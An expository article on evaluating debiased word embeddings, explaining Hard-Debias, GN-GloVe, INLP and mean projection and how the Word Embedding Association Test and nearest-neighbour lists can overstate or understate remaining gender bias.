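# Nearest-neighbour lists and the Word Embedding Association Test as checks on debiased word embeddings

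## Word embeddings, debiasing, and the two claims a check must support

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Programs for tasks such as web search or sorting CVs can then compute with words as if they were points in space. An embedding is static if each word has the same vector in every context; newer language models compute a new vector for each occurrence. Because people wrote the text an embedding is learned from, its vectors pick up their stereotypes. Debiasing means changing an embedding so that it carries less information about a social attribute such as gender.

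Researchers who publish a debiased embedding usually claim that the bias is gone and that the words still mean what they meant. Two common kinds of evidence are lists of the words closest to some sample words, before and after debiasing, and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a statistic adapted from psychology. Most of the experiments on how far this evidence supports the claims date from 2016 to 2022. They treat gender as binary, which leaves out nonbinary people and words such as singular "they". Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limitation of their own work in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*.

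### Words as vectors

Much of the debiasing literature goes back to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied an embedding that the word2vec algorithm had produced from Google News articles. It represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. No single number has a readable meaning. The information is in how the vectors compare with one another, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

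A raw count would make nursing look like a male occupation, since "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". This is probably because writers omit what readers already assume. The embedding nonetheless places "nurse" nearer to the female words.

The usual measure of how alike two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

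Here u·v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Many researchers first scale every vector to length one, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. To find a word's nearest neighbours, researchers compute its cosine similarity with every other word in the vocabulary and keep the k words with the highest values. Papers on debiasing have used a k of 3, of 100 and, in one case, of half the dataset, so "the neighbours" can refer to sets of very different sizes.

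Differences between vectors carry meaning as well. In the Google News embedding, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so arithmetic can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker", and pairs a father who is a doctor with a mother who is a nurse. Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers judge 150 word pairs that the embedding produced as analogies to "she" and "he". For 29 pairs, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", at least five of the ten judges saw a gender stereotype. For 72, at least five found the pairing appropriate.

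### The gender direction

To remove gender from a space of word vectors, one first has to find the direction that represents it. The simplest method is to subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and use the difference as the gender direction. Single pairs are noisy, though, because words can have other uses; "man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs ("she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", "Mary" and "John" and so on), computed the ten differences, and used their first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. In *VERB*, a visualisation tool for debiasing, Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021) also describe using the difference between the average of some female words and the average of some male ones, or the direction perpendicular to the boundary that a classifier draws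 between the two sets.

Each method produces a vector g of length one. A word's bias by projection is v·g, the component of its vector v along g. In the Google News embedding, the most extreme occupations are homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end and maestro, skipper and protégé at the "he" end. Occupations' projections onto g correlate with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51), so the direction tracks something that people recognise.

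Projection removes the component:

v' = v − (v·g)g

Because g has length one, v'·g = v·g − v·g = 0. If gender were the first of three coordinates and "nurse" had the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), projection would turn it into (0, 0.8, 0). Real gender components are much smaller. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average size of 0.08 over 327 occupation words. For two words of length one with components of that size, the gender direction contributes 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their cosine similarity, so projection changes the similarity very little.

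Projection removes all gender information only if that information lies along the removed directions. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, call this assumption the linear bias subspace hypothesis, which holds that a linear subspace contains all of the gender information and that projecting every vector onto the perpendicular space removes it. Projection also has the advantage of moving each vector to the closest point in that space. The subspace may have more than one dimension. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found that the first principal component of the pair differences accounts for about 48% of their variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%.

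### Gender as stereotype and gender as meaning

Word embeddings should keep some associations with gender. "Queen" should be closer to "woman" than to "man" because being female is part of what the word means, but the definition of "nurse" does not include a gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore divide the vocabulary into gender-specific words, such as "brother" or "businesswoman", and gender-neutral words, such as "flight attendant" or "shoes", and want to change only the neutral ones. They picked 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary. They admit that the division is partly subjective. For example, "nursing" is neutral when it means the profession but gender-specific when it means nursing a baby, and "rabbi" used to be a male word but no longer is in Reform congregations.

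### Four methods of debiasing

Hard-Debias, the main method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, changes a finished embedding in two steps. The neutralising step applies the projection formula to each gender-neutral word and scales the result back to length one. The equalising step takes gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" and averages the parts of their vectors that are perpendicular to g. Using the average, ν, it sets one word to ν + cg and the other to ν − cg, with c = √(1 − ‖ν‖²) so that each has length one. A neutral word w now has no component along g, so its dot product with either member of the pair is w·ν. For example, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". Equalising also removes other differences between the paired words, such as the fact that one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it.

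GN-GloVe starts earlier, during training. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that a mistake in the list of neutral words carries over into everything Hard-Debias does, and that fields such as medicine sometimes need the gender information. They split each vector into a long neutral part and one last coordinate reserved for gender. The training objective has three terms:

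J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is the standard GloVe objective, which fits dot products of word vectors to the logarithm of how often two words occur together. J_D pushes male and female words, as fixed by definition, apart in the last coordinate. J_E applies to the other coordinates of neutral words and penalises any component along the gender direction, which the program re-estimates at the start of each pass through the data. The two weights λ set how much J_D and J_E count relative to J_G. A user who doesn't want gender information can drop the last coordinate. For occupation words, the average component along the "he" and "she" direction was 0.080 in plain GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after Hard-Debias.

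Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) has a stricter target, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls linear guarding. An attribute is linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it better than always guessing the most common label. (A linear classifier labels each word by which side of a flat boundary it falls on.) INLP trains a linear classifier to tell male-leaning from female-leaning words, projects out the direction it used, and repeats with a new classifier on what is left until no classifier succeeds. The projections combine into one matrix P, so that v' = Pv.

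Ravfogel and colleagues took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words and selected 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral ones. They labelled each word by its original position along the "he" and "she" direction, so the method still relies on bias by projection to decide which words count as biased. A linear classifier at first separated the two genders with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. Ten rounds of removing learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%.

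Mean projection achieves a similar result in one step. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compute the average vector of the male-leaning words, μ⁺, and of the female-leaning words, μ⁻. They then use a single projection to remove each word vector's component along the difference w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, scaled to length one. Afterwards the two averages coincide, because they differed only along w. With two classes, a linear classifier's accuracy was 50.6% after one projection, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level.

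*LEACE* (2023) proves that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average vector, so mean projection achieves guarding by construction, at least for the words that went into the averages. The theorem measures prediction by convex loss functions, the kind used to train classifiers, which is slightly different from counting correct answers. Suppose nine male-leaning words sit at 1 on a line and a tenth at −9, while ten female-leaning words all sit at 0. Both averages are 0, yet a cut at 0.5 labels 19 of the 20 words correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn about such outliers, though mean projection worked well in their data.

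Linear guarding is designed to protect only against linear classifiers. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection.

### Two claims, and why neither is enough alone

The claim of removal is that the unwanted association is gone, and it can be made in stronger or weaker forms. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted neutral words such as "nurse" to be equally close to "he" and "she", but they also wanted to reduce gender associations among the neutral words themselves. In their embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. Achieving the narrower aim does not guarantee the wider one. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that Hard-Debias and GN-GloVe, which both define bias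 by projection onto the gender direction, substantially reduce bias by that definition but leave much of it in the similarities between neutral words.

Preservation is the claim that debiasing has left the rest of the meaning intact. The vector for "football" should stay near those of other words about football, and the vector for "father" should still mark it as male. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) explains that preservation matters in practice because a program may no longer do its job if its vectors have lost too much information.

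A check on debiasing must test both whether the bias was removed and whether the other meaning was preserved, because a useless method can pass either test alone. Multiplying every vector in the embedding by the zero matrix turns every word into a list of zeros, so no classifier can find gender in it, but all other information is lost too. The cosine of a zero vector is undefined, but mapping every word to the same non-zero vector does equal damage and leaves "nurse" exactly as similar to "he" as to "she". Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, identify such constant mappings as trivial solutions that their method has to rule out. Leaving the embedding unchanged would pass a test of preservation, since it keeps all the meaning, but it removes none of the bias.

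Between the extremes, the aims conflict because gender correlates with information one wants to keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a program that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with one gender, so erasing gender from the input may also make the program worse at recognising professions. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured this trade-off for GloVe vectors. One version of their method reduced even a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 51.8%, while the correlation between the embedding's similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

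To show that debiasing removed bias, researchers typically report WEAT scores, usually with a classifier's accuracy. To show that it preserved meaning, they report nearest neighbours or benchmarks of human similarity ratings. Ravfogel and colleagues did both for INLP. They reported three association tests that no longer found a significant link between names and stereotyped words, and listed the neighbours of 40 random words before and after debiasing in an appendix. Researchers still divide the evidence this way. For example, Kresin and colleagues use WEAT to measure the associations that remain after projection, and they measure damage to meaning by the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that are the same before and after.

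## How the Word Embedding Association Test works

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure associations that people may not admit to or even notice. Participants pair words from different categories and respond much faster when they find the categories similar. In an early study, 32 participants paired flowers with pleasant words faster than they paired insects with pleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to word embeddings by replacing reaction times with cosine similarities.

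The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) was designed to check whether an embedding learned from ordinary text contains the same associations that psychologists find in people. Researchers later used it to check debiased embeddings. WEAT requires only lists of words, so there is no need to define a gender direction first.

### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT takes four lists of words. Two are target sets of equal size, X and Y, such as "engineer" and "scientist" against "nurse" and "librarian". The other two are attribute sets, A and B, such as "man" and "male" against "woman" and "female". The calculation starts with the association of each single target word w:

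s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that w is closer, on average, to the words in A. The test statistic adds up the associations of the words in X and subtracts those of the words in Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

The effect size d takes the difference between the two sets' averages and divides it by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together:

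d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X ∪ Y

The null hypothesis is that X and Y do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B. To test it, one pools the target words, divides the pool into two new sets of equal size, Xᵢ and Yᵢ, in every possible way, and counts how often the new sets produce a larger test statistic than the real ones:

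p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

Suppose that "engineer" and "scientist" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with the male words relative to the female ones, and that "nurse" and "librarian" have −0.02 and −0.06. The two pairs average 0.08 and −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The overall mean is 0.02, and the four associations differ from it by 0.08, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.08. The mean of the squared differences is 0.004, so the standard deviation is about 0.063 and d = 0.12 / 0.063, or about 1.90. The maximum is 2, which occurs when all the words in X share one value and all the words in Y share another. Because d is a ratio, it would still be 1.90 if all four associations were ten times smaller.

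Even an effect size close to the maximum may not be significant when it comes from so few words. The test statistic is 0.16 − (−0.08) = 0.24, and there are only six ways to divide four words into an X and a Y of two words each. None gives more than 0.24, so the formula gives p = 0. In the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) use the more cautious "greater than or equal to", which also counts the real division and makes p one in six, or 0.17.

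May and colleagues also examined the original program, which computes d using the sample standard deviation. This divides the sum of squares by one less than the number of words, which lowers d from 1.90 to 1.64 in the example. With 16 target words, the two versions of d differ by about 3%.

### What the original tests found

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on an existing GloVe embedding, trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, and found the expected association in every one. They took the word lists from earlier psychological studies and dropped some names that were too rare in the text. They began with harmless associations. The embedding associated flowers with pleasant words more strongly than it did insects, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the IAT. It also associated musical instruments with pleasant words more strongly than weapons, and European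 American names more strongly than African American names (effect size 1.41).

Two of the tests used names from a field experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 otherwise identical CVs. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, those names were again more strongly associated with pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

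Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but those labels don't apply directly to WEAT. The variation is between people in the IAT but between words in WEAT, so a WEAT effect size of 1.50 doesn't mean that the embedding is more biased than the IAT participants, whose effect size was 1.35.

The best evidence that the cosines track something real comes from a comparison with employment statistics. For this, Caliskan and colleagues used a variant for single words, which divides a word's association by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words:

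[mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A ∪ B

They computed it for 50 occupations, using words such as "woman" and "she" against words such as "man" and "he", and compared the results with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84. These correlations depend on some selection of the words. The embedding had no vectors for phrases, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that could not be shortened this way. They also used an algorithm to discard the 20% of names whose vectors least resembled those of other names, since a name such as "Will" is also a verb.

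In a 2016 draft of the paper, Caliskan and colleagues repeated all the tests on a second embedding, trained on Google News, and again found large, statistically significant effects. The gender associations of occupation words in the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.88.

This is good evidence that WEAT detects associations in an unaltered embedding, but much weaker evidence that it does so in a debiased one. The correlation with employment relies on distances to words such as "she" and "he", which debiasing is meant to change. After debiasing, a low score may mean that the information about gender has gone, or only that it no longer shows up in those distances. "Bias" is also an awkward name for what the test measures, because the correlation shows that part of it is accurate information about who does which job.

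### The three gender tests

Researchers who debias for gender mostly use tests 6, 7 and 8 of the original ten. Each has four lists of eight words, given here in alphabetical order:

| Test | Target set X | Target set Y | Attribute set A | Attribute set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Male names: Bill, Greg, Jeff, John, Kevin, Mike, Paul, Steve | Female names: Amy, Ann, Diana, Donna, Joan, Kate, Lisa, Sarah | Career: business, career, corporation, executive, management, office, professional, salary | Family: children, cousins, family, home, marriage, parents, relatives, wedding |
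| 7 | Maths: addition, algebra, calculus, computation, equations, geometry, math, numbers | Arts: art, dance, drama, literature, novel, poetry, sculpture, symphony | Male terms: boy, brother, he, him, his, male, man, son | Female terms: daughter, female, girl, her, hers, she, sister, woman |
| 8 | Science: astronomy, chemistry, Einstein, experiment, NASA, physics, science, technology | Arts: art, dance, drama, literature, novel, poetry, Shakespeare, symphony | Male terms: brother, father, grandfather, he, him, his, son, uncle | Female terms: aunt, daughter, grandmother, her, hers, mother, she, sister |

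In the original GloVe embedding, the effect sizes were 1.81 for career and family (p = 0.001), 1.06 for maths and arts (p = 0.018), and 1.24 for science and arts (p = 0.01). The last two, Tests 7 and 8, share seven of their eight arts words, so they are far from independent.

Researchers still use the same lists. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports results for all ten tests on seven models. Its effect sizes on test 6 were 1.72 for a smaller GloVe embedding and 1.89 for the Google News embedding. Other researchers have adapted the method to sentences, images, speech and video.

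### What the p-value can show

There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 target words into two sets of eight, so an exact p-value is a multiple of 1/12,870 (about 0.00008). It is 0 only if every word in X has an association at least as high as every word in Y, so that no division scores higher than the real one. Caliskan and colleagues estimated the p-value with a program that drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to the results and measured the area in its tail. May and colleagues switched to counting every division for small sets because their data did not always follow a normal curve.

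This procedure reshuffles only the target words and keeps the attribute words fixed, so a small p-value in test 7 does not guarantee that eight other male and eight other female words would give the same result. The test also treats each s(w, A, B) as a single data point, although it is an average over 16 cosines that may differ considerably. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to this use of averages and to the small samples. They easily obtained similar results with data generated from a model that lacked the bias in question, so they think the usual calculations create "false confidence". They propose a statistical model that accounts for the uncertainty at each level.

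A large p-value after debiasing does not prove that the bias has gone, because with only eight words per set, an association has to be strong to be significant. In *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019), Karve, Ungar and Sedoc tested a method that shrinks the main directions of variation among gendered words instead of deleting them. When they used first names to find those directions in GloVe, the effect size for career and family fell from 1.78 to 0.78, with a p-value of 0.07. The remaining association is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but its effect size is just below what psychologists call large.

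The test is also one-sided: it counts only divisions that produce a larger association in the expected direction, so a strong association in the opposite direction gives a p-value close to 1. Karve and colleagues therefore take a p-value of at least 0.05 to indicate a lack of bias only "in the positive direction". When they applied Hard-Debias to the Google News embedding, the effect size for maths and arts went from 1.00 to between −1.07 and −1.17, depending on the list of gendered words they gave the method. Maths had become more female than arts by about as much as it had been more male. The p-values were 0.99 or 1.00, so a researcher who looked only at them would have concluded that Hard-Debias worked. On the same embedding, the effect size for career and family fell only from 1.81 to between 1.55 and 1.59 and was still highly significant.

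### The test after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg ran the three gender tests on embeddings debiased with Hard-Debias and GN-GloVe, but they changed the lists. Tests 7 and 8 use words such as "brother" and "she", which both methods already handle well. If all the attribute words came from pairs that Hard-Debias had equalised, every neutral target word would have an association of zero, and the test would merely confirm that the program had run. Gonen and Goldberg therefore replaced the gendered words with the male and female first names from test 6. Ravfogel and colleagues followed them when they evaluated INLP. These are the p-values after debiasing:

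| Method | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debias | 0 | 0.00016 | 0.0467 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.000077 | 0.00031 | 0.0064 |
| INLP | 0.855 | 0.302 | 0.761 |

All six results for Hard-Debias and GN-GloVe are significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value of 0.00016 for Hard-Debias corresponds to 2 of the 12,870 divisions, and the 0.00031 for GN-GloVe to 4. If the 0 is also an exact count, then after Hard-Debias every male name was still closer to the career words, relative to the family words, than every female name was. The result for science and arts is much less secure, because 0.0467 corresponds to 601 divisions and another 43 would have pushed it over the threshold.

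These figures show that an association between names and stereotyped words survives both methods, but not how much of it survives, because Gonen and Goldberg give neither effect sizes nor the p-values before debiasing. The result for maths and arts conflicts with the reversal that Karve and colleagues found for Hard-Debias, although both teams say they used names and both started from the Google News embedding. One possible reason is that Gonen and Goldberg used the vectors Bolukbasi and colleagues had published, which have length one, while Karve and colleagues did not rescale theirs.

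For INLP, the p-values are too high to suggest any remaining association in the expected direction. Each way of dividing the target words into two sets has a counterpart with the sets swapped and the sign reversed, so a p-value above 0.5 means that the association, if anything, runs slightly the other way. The 0.302 for maths and arts probably reflects a small effect, because p-values close to 0.3 go with effect sizes between about 0.2 and 0.35 in the tables of Karve and colleagues. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the strong association between the groups no longer exists, which is fair for these names and words. Their embedding ignores capital letters, so the name "Bill" has the same vector as the word "bill".

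### When the test words also guided the debiasing

INLP's good results raise a question of circularity. WEAT does not require a gender direction, but its attribute lists define one implicitly. For vectors of length one, a word's average cosine with several others is its dot product with their average vector. If ā is the average of the vectors in A and b̄ the average of those in B, then

s(w, A, B) = w·ā − w·b̄ = w·(ā − b̄)

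WEAT therefore measures each target word only along the direction ā − b̄. Debiasing an embedding by mean projection, with A and B as the two groups of words, removes exactly this direction, so w·(ā − b̄) becomes 0 for every word in the vocabulary. (Cosines may still differ slightly, because projection shortens some vectors more than others.) The embedding would then pass the test however much gender information remained in other directions.

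Of the 16 gendered words in test 7, 12 are among the ten pairs that define the gender direction in Hard-Debias, as are 8 of the 16 in test 8. Running the original tests on a Hard-Debias embedding therefore largely checks the method on its own input. If first names replace the gendered words, the only word that overlaps is "John".

Using first names does not solve the problem for INLP, because the thousands of gender-leaning words Ravfogel and colleagues trained it on probably include common first names. INLP clearly changed the embeddings of the names in the test. The nearest neighbours of "john" were "james", "william" and "paul" before debiasing, and "deere", "scatman" and "betjeman" afterwards. These new neighbours appear with "John" in the names of a tractor maker, a singer and a poet. The neighbours of "mike" changed from "brian", "chris" and "dave" to "mignola", "birbiglia" and "dave".

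Once the male and female names no longer differ as groups, their associations with career and family words can't differ much either. The high p-values may therefore result from removing gender information from the names, even if words like "salary" and "wedding" still carry it. Ravfogel and colleagues found that much of the bias remained among the neighbours of occupation words.

The remedy is to keep the words used to learn the direction separate from the test words, as with training and test data elsewhere in machine learning. Rathore and colleagues treat the overlap as overfitting, because a direction learned from the test words may not work for the rest of the vocabulary. They point out that on a related test, which compares how male and female words rank a list of occupations, projecting out the difference between two group averages would have earned a perfect score if they had computed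 the averages from the test words.

They used first names to find the gender direction instead, and ran WEAT with gendered words such as "man" and "woman" and with adjectives such as "brave" and "shy". The effect size was 1.59 before debiasing. Projecting out the difference between the average male and the average female name reduced it only to 1.10. Their best method, which searched for the direction that most reduced WEAT scores on a different set of words, reduced it to 0.90.

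## When the association test reports too much bias or too little

A WEAT score can mislead even if researchers test with words they didn't use for debiasing. It can show an association that the training text never contained, and it can be zero when every target word leans towards one gender. Researchers who rely on the score may therefore reject a debiasing method that works or accept one that doesn't.

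### Attribute words of unequal frequency

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT can report bias in a word that is neutral in the training text. Their Proposition 1 covers the simplest case, with one attribute word on each side, a and b. For word2vec, a target word w is neutral if it is equally likely to occur near a and near b.

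The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The embedding reproduces the statistics of the text exactly, with no error from squeezing them into a few hundred numbers.
- Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words, and these differ only by a constant factor.
- The squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of its frequency.

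Under the first two assumptions, neutrality means that w·a = w·b. WEAT, however, compares cosines, which also divide by the lengths of a and b:

s(w) = w·a / (‖w‖‖a‖) − w·b / (‖w‖‖b‖) = (w·a / ‖w‖) × (1/‖a‖ − 1/‖b‖)

If w has length 2, a has length 4, b has length 5 and both dot products are 2, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20. The neutral word gets an association of 0.05 with a. The association is zero only if a and b have the same length, which by the third assumption means the same frequency. (It is also zero if both dot products are zero, an exception that the proposition overlooks.)

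The effect size makes this worse. The factor (1/‖a‖ − 1/‖b‖) is the same for every target word, so it cancels when d divides by the standard deviation, leaving only a comparison of how close X and Y are to gendered words in general. In this idealised case, a slight difference in frequency produces just as large a d as a large one. Projection can cause the same problem in a debiased embedding. Removing the direction a − b from the neutral words makes w·a equal to w·b, but the cosines still differ if a and b keep their original, unequal lengths. Hard-Debias avoids this by scaling every vector to length one.

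Ethayarajh and colleagues think the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Counts in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on this. In English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, and "man" is nearly twice as common as "woman".

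They also tested whether frequency alone can produce a gender score. They used the gendered words from test 7 to compute an association for every other word in the vocabulary. In an existing GloVe embedding, roughly the 3,000 most common words had a male association on average, and rarer words had a female one. Common words might really appear near male words more often, so they removed any real associations by shuffling all 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia at random, five times, and trained new embeddings on the shuffled text. The average male bias of words still grew with their frequency in both word2vec and GloVe, and it was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences.

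Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, and left "she" at more than 3 million. Because they chose the sentences at random, "he" still appeared in the same kinds of context, but in GloVe "war" and "battle" could end up more female than "hostess", and "lioness" more male than "wrestler". In FastText, a relative of word2vec, every word leaned female once "he" was rare enough.

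These experiments measured single words. The WEAT effect size partly avoids the problem, because a shift that is the same for every word cancels when WEAT subtracts the associations of Y from those of X. The shift in GloVe depended on the frequency of the target word, so it would not cancel if, say, the maths words were rarer than the arts words.

Word frequency has also distorted a real application of WEAT, the use of social media to compare prejudice across regions. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) found that embeddings tend to group rare words with negative ones and frequent words with positive ones. Black names are rare in data from places where few Black Americans live, so WEAT shows an anti-Black association there regardless of what people write. The paper calls this result "a complete methodological artifact".

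### Which words go into the sets

Proposition 2 of Ethayarajh and colleagues concerns very small target sets. If X and Y each contain one word, with associations s₁ and s₂, the numerator of d is s₁ − s₂. The mean lies halfway between the two values, so each differs from it by |s₁ − s₂|/2, and this is also the standard deviation. Therefore

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

When the test compares only two target words, the effect size is always at its maximum in one direction or the other. The test rates "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman", with d = 2 in both cases. For "dog" and "cat", with "manly" and "womanly" as attribute words, the effect size was at its maximum even though the test statistic was only 0.001.

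Two words can be divided into an X and a Y in only two ways, so p can only be 0 or 0.5. A p-value of 0 therefore means very little here, although Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such results as highly significant because p = 0.

With eight words in each set, d is no longer automatically extreme. Let r be the difference between the averages of X and Y, divided by the typical spread of associations within the sets (the square root of the average of the two variances). For sets of equal size,

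d = r / √(1 + r²/4)

Let r be the difference between the two sets' mean associations, divided by the standard deviation within each set. The effect size d is then 0.89 when r is 1, 1.41 when r is 2 and 1.79 when r is 4. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that d can reach its maximum of 2 only if all the words within each set have the same association. The original effect size of 1.81 for career and family therefore required the male names to have similar associations to one another, and the female names to do the same.

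Words in a set may have similar associations simply because they have similar meanings. If all eight arts words shared one vector and all eight maths words shared another, d would be 2 or −2 for almost any attribute words, gendered or not. Real lists fall between this extreme and eight independent words.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, scored the words in the eight-word lists for maths, arts, science, career and family against 23 gendered pairs, such as "father" and "mother". The scores of words in the same list mostly rose and fell together as the pair changed. This is reassuring, because it suggests that the words in a list measure the same thing. But it also means that eight target words provide less evidence than eight independent measurements would, and that averaging over them doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of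 gendered words.

The choice of gendered words matters a good deal. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) compared ten gendered pairs on 320 occupations and recorded whether each pair made an occupation look male or female. For scores that subtract one cosine from another, as WEAT does, agreement between pairs was only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, whether "professor" looked male or female depended on the pair. WEAT averages over eight gendered words on each side, which should make it steadier than any one pair.

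Longer lists can also weaken an association. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a version of WEAT with longer attribute lists and a larger set of first names, in which male and female names were much less separated than in the original results. For *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected the word lists used in earlier studies and found little guidance on how to choose such lists. Randomness in training is a smaller worry. When Du and colleagues trained each embedding 32 times from different random starting points, most words kept similar scores.

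A researcher evaluating a debiasing method can try several word lists and report the one with the best result. Using the lists from Caliskan and colleagues prevents this, but it doesn't make those eight words representative.

### Associations that cancel out

Schröder and colleagues set two requirements for a bias score. A score is "trustworthy" if it shows no bias only when every target word is equally close to both groups of attribute words. It is "comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute words. They prove that the single-word association s meets only the first requirement and that the effect size d meets only the second.

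The result for s follows from rewriting it. If â and b̂ are the averages of the attribute vectors in A and B, after scaling each vector to length one, then

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The largest possible association is therefore ‖â − b̂‖, which differs between embeddings. If debiasing moves the two groups of gendered words closer together, s can shrink for every target word even if the angle between the word's vector and â − b̂ stays the same.

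The effect size can miss bias because it compares averages. Suppose that X contains two words with associations of 0.2 and −0.2, and so does Y. Both averages are 0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so d = 0/0.2 = 0, although all four words are biased. A debiasing method could produce this result by overcorrecting some words. If both words in X start at 0.2 and both words in Y at −0.2, d is 2. Reversing the sign of one word's association in each set reduces d to 0 without making any association weaker.

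A bias that all the target words share disappears from d too. An earlier paper by Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), distinguishes stereotype, where some words lean towards one group and others towards another, from skew, where the words on average lean the same way. If X and Y each contain words with associations of 0.25 and 0.15, every word leans male but d is again 0. If all the associations are equal, d is undefined because the standard deviation is zero. This includes the ideal outcome of debiasing, in which every association is zero.

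Such cases also affect comparisons between sets of words. Schröder and colleagues found that in DistilBERT, a small language model, a short list of stereotyped job titles separated more clearly into male and female groups than a longer list did, but had a lower effect size.

### A smaller bias with the same score

Because d is a ratio, it can miss a real reduction in bias. In the earlier example, with "engineer" and "scientist" as X and "nurse" and "librarian" as Y, dividing all four associations by ten changes the calculation as follows:

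| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of X | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Average of Y | −0.04 | −0.004 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Standard deviation | 0.063 | 0.0063 |
| Effect size d | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The p-value also stays the same, because dividing every association by ten doesn't change which splits of the words score higher than the real one.

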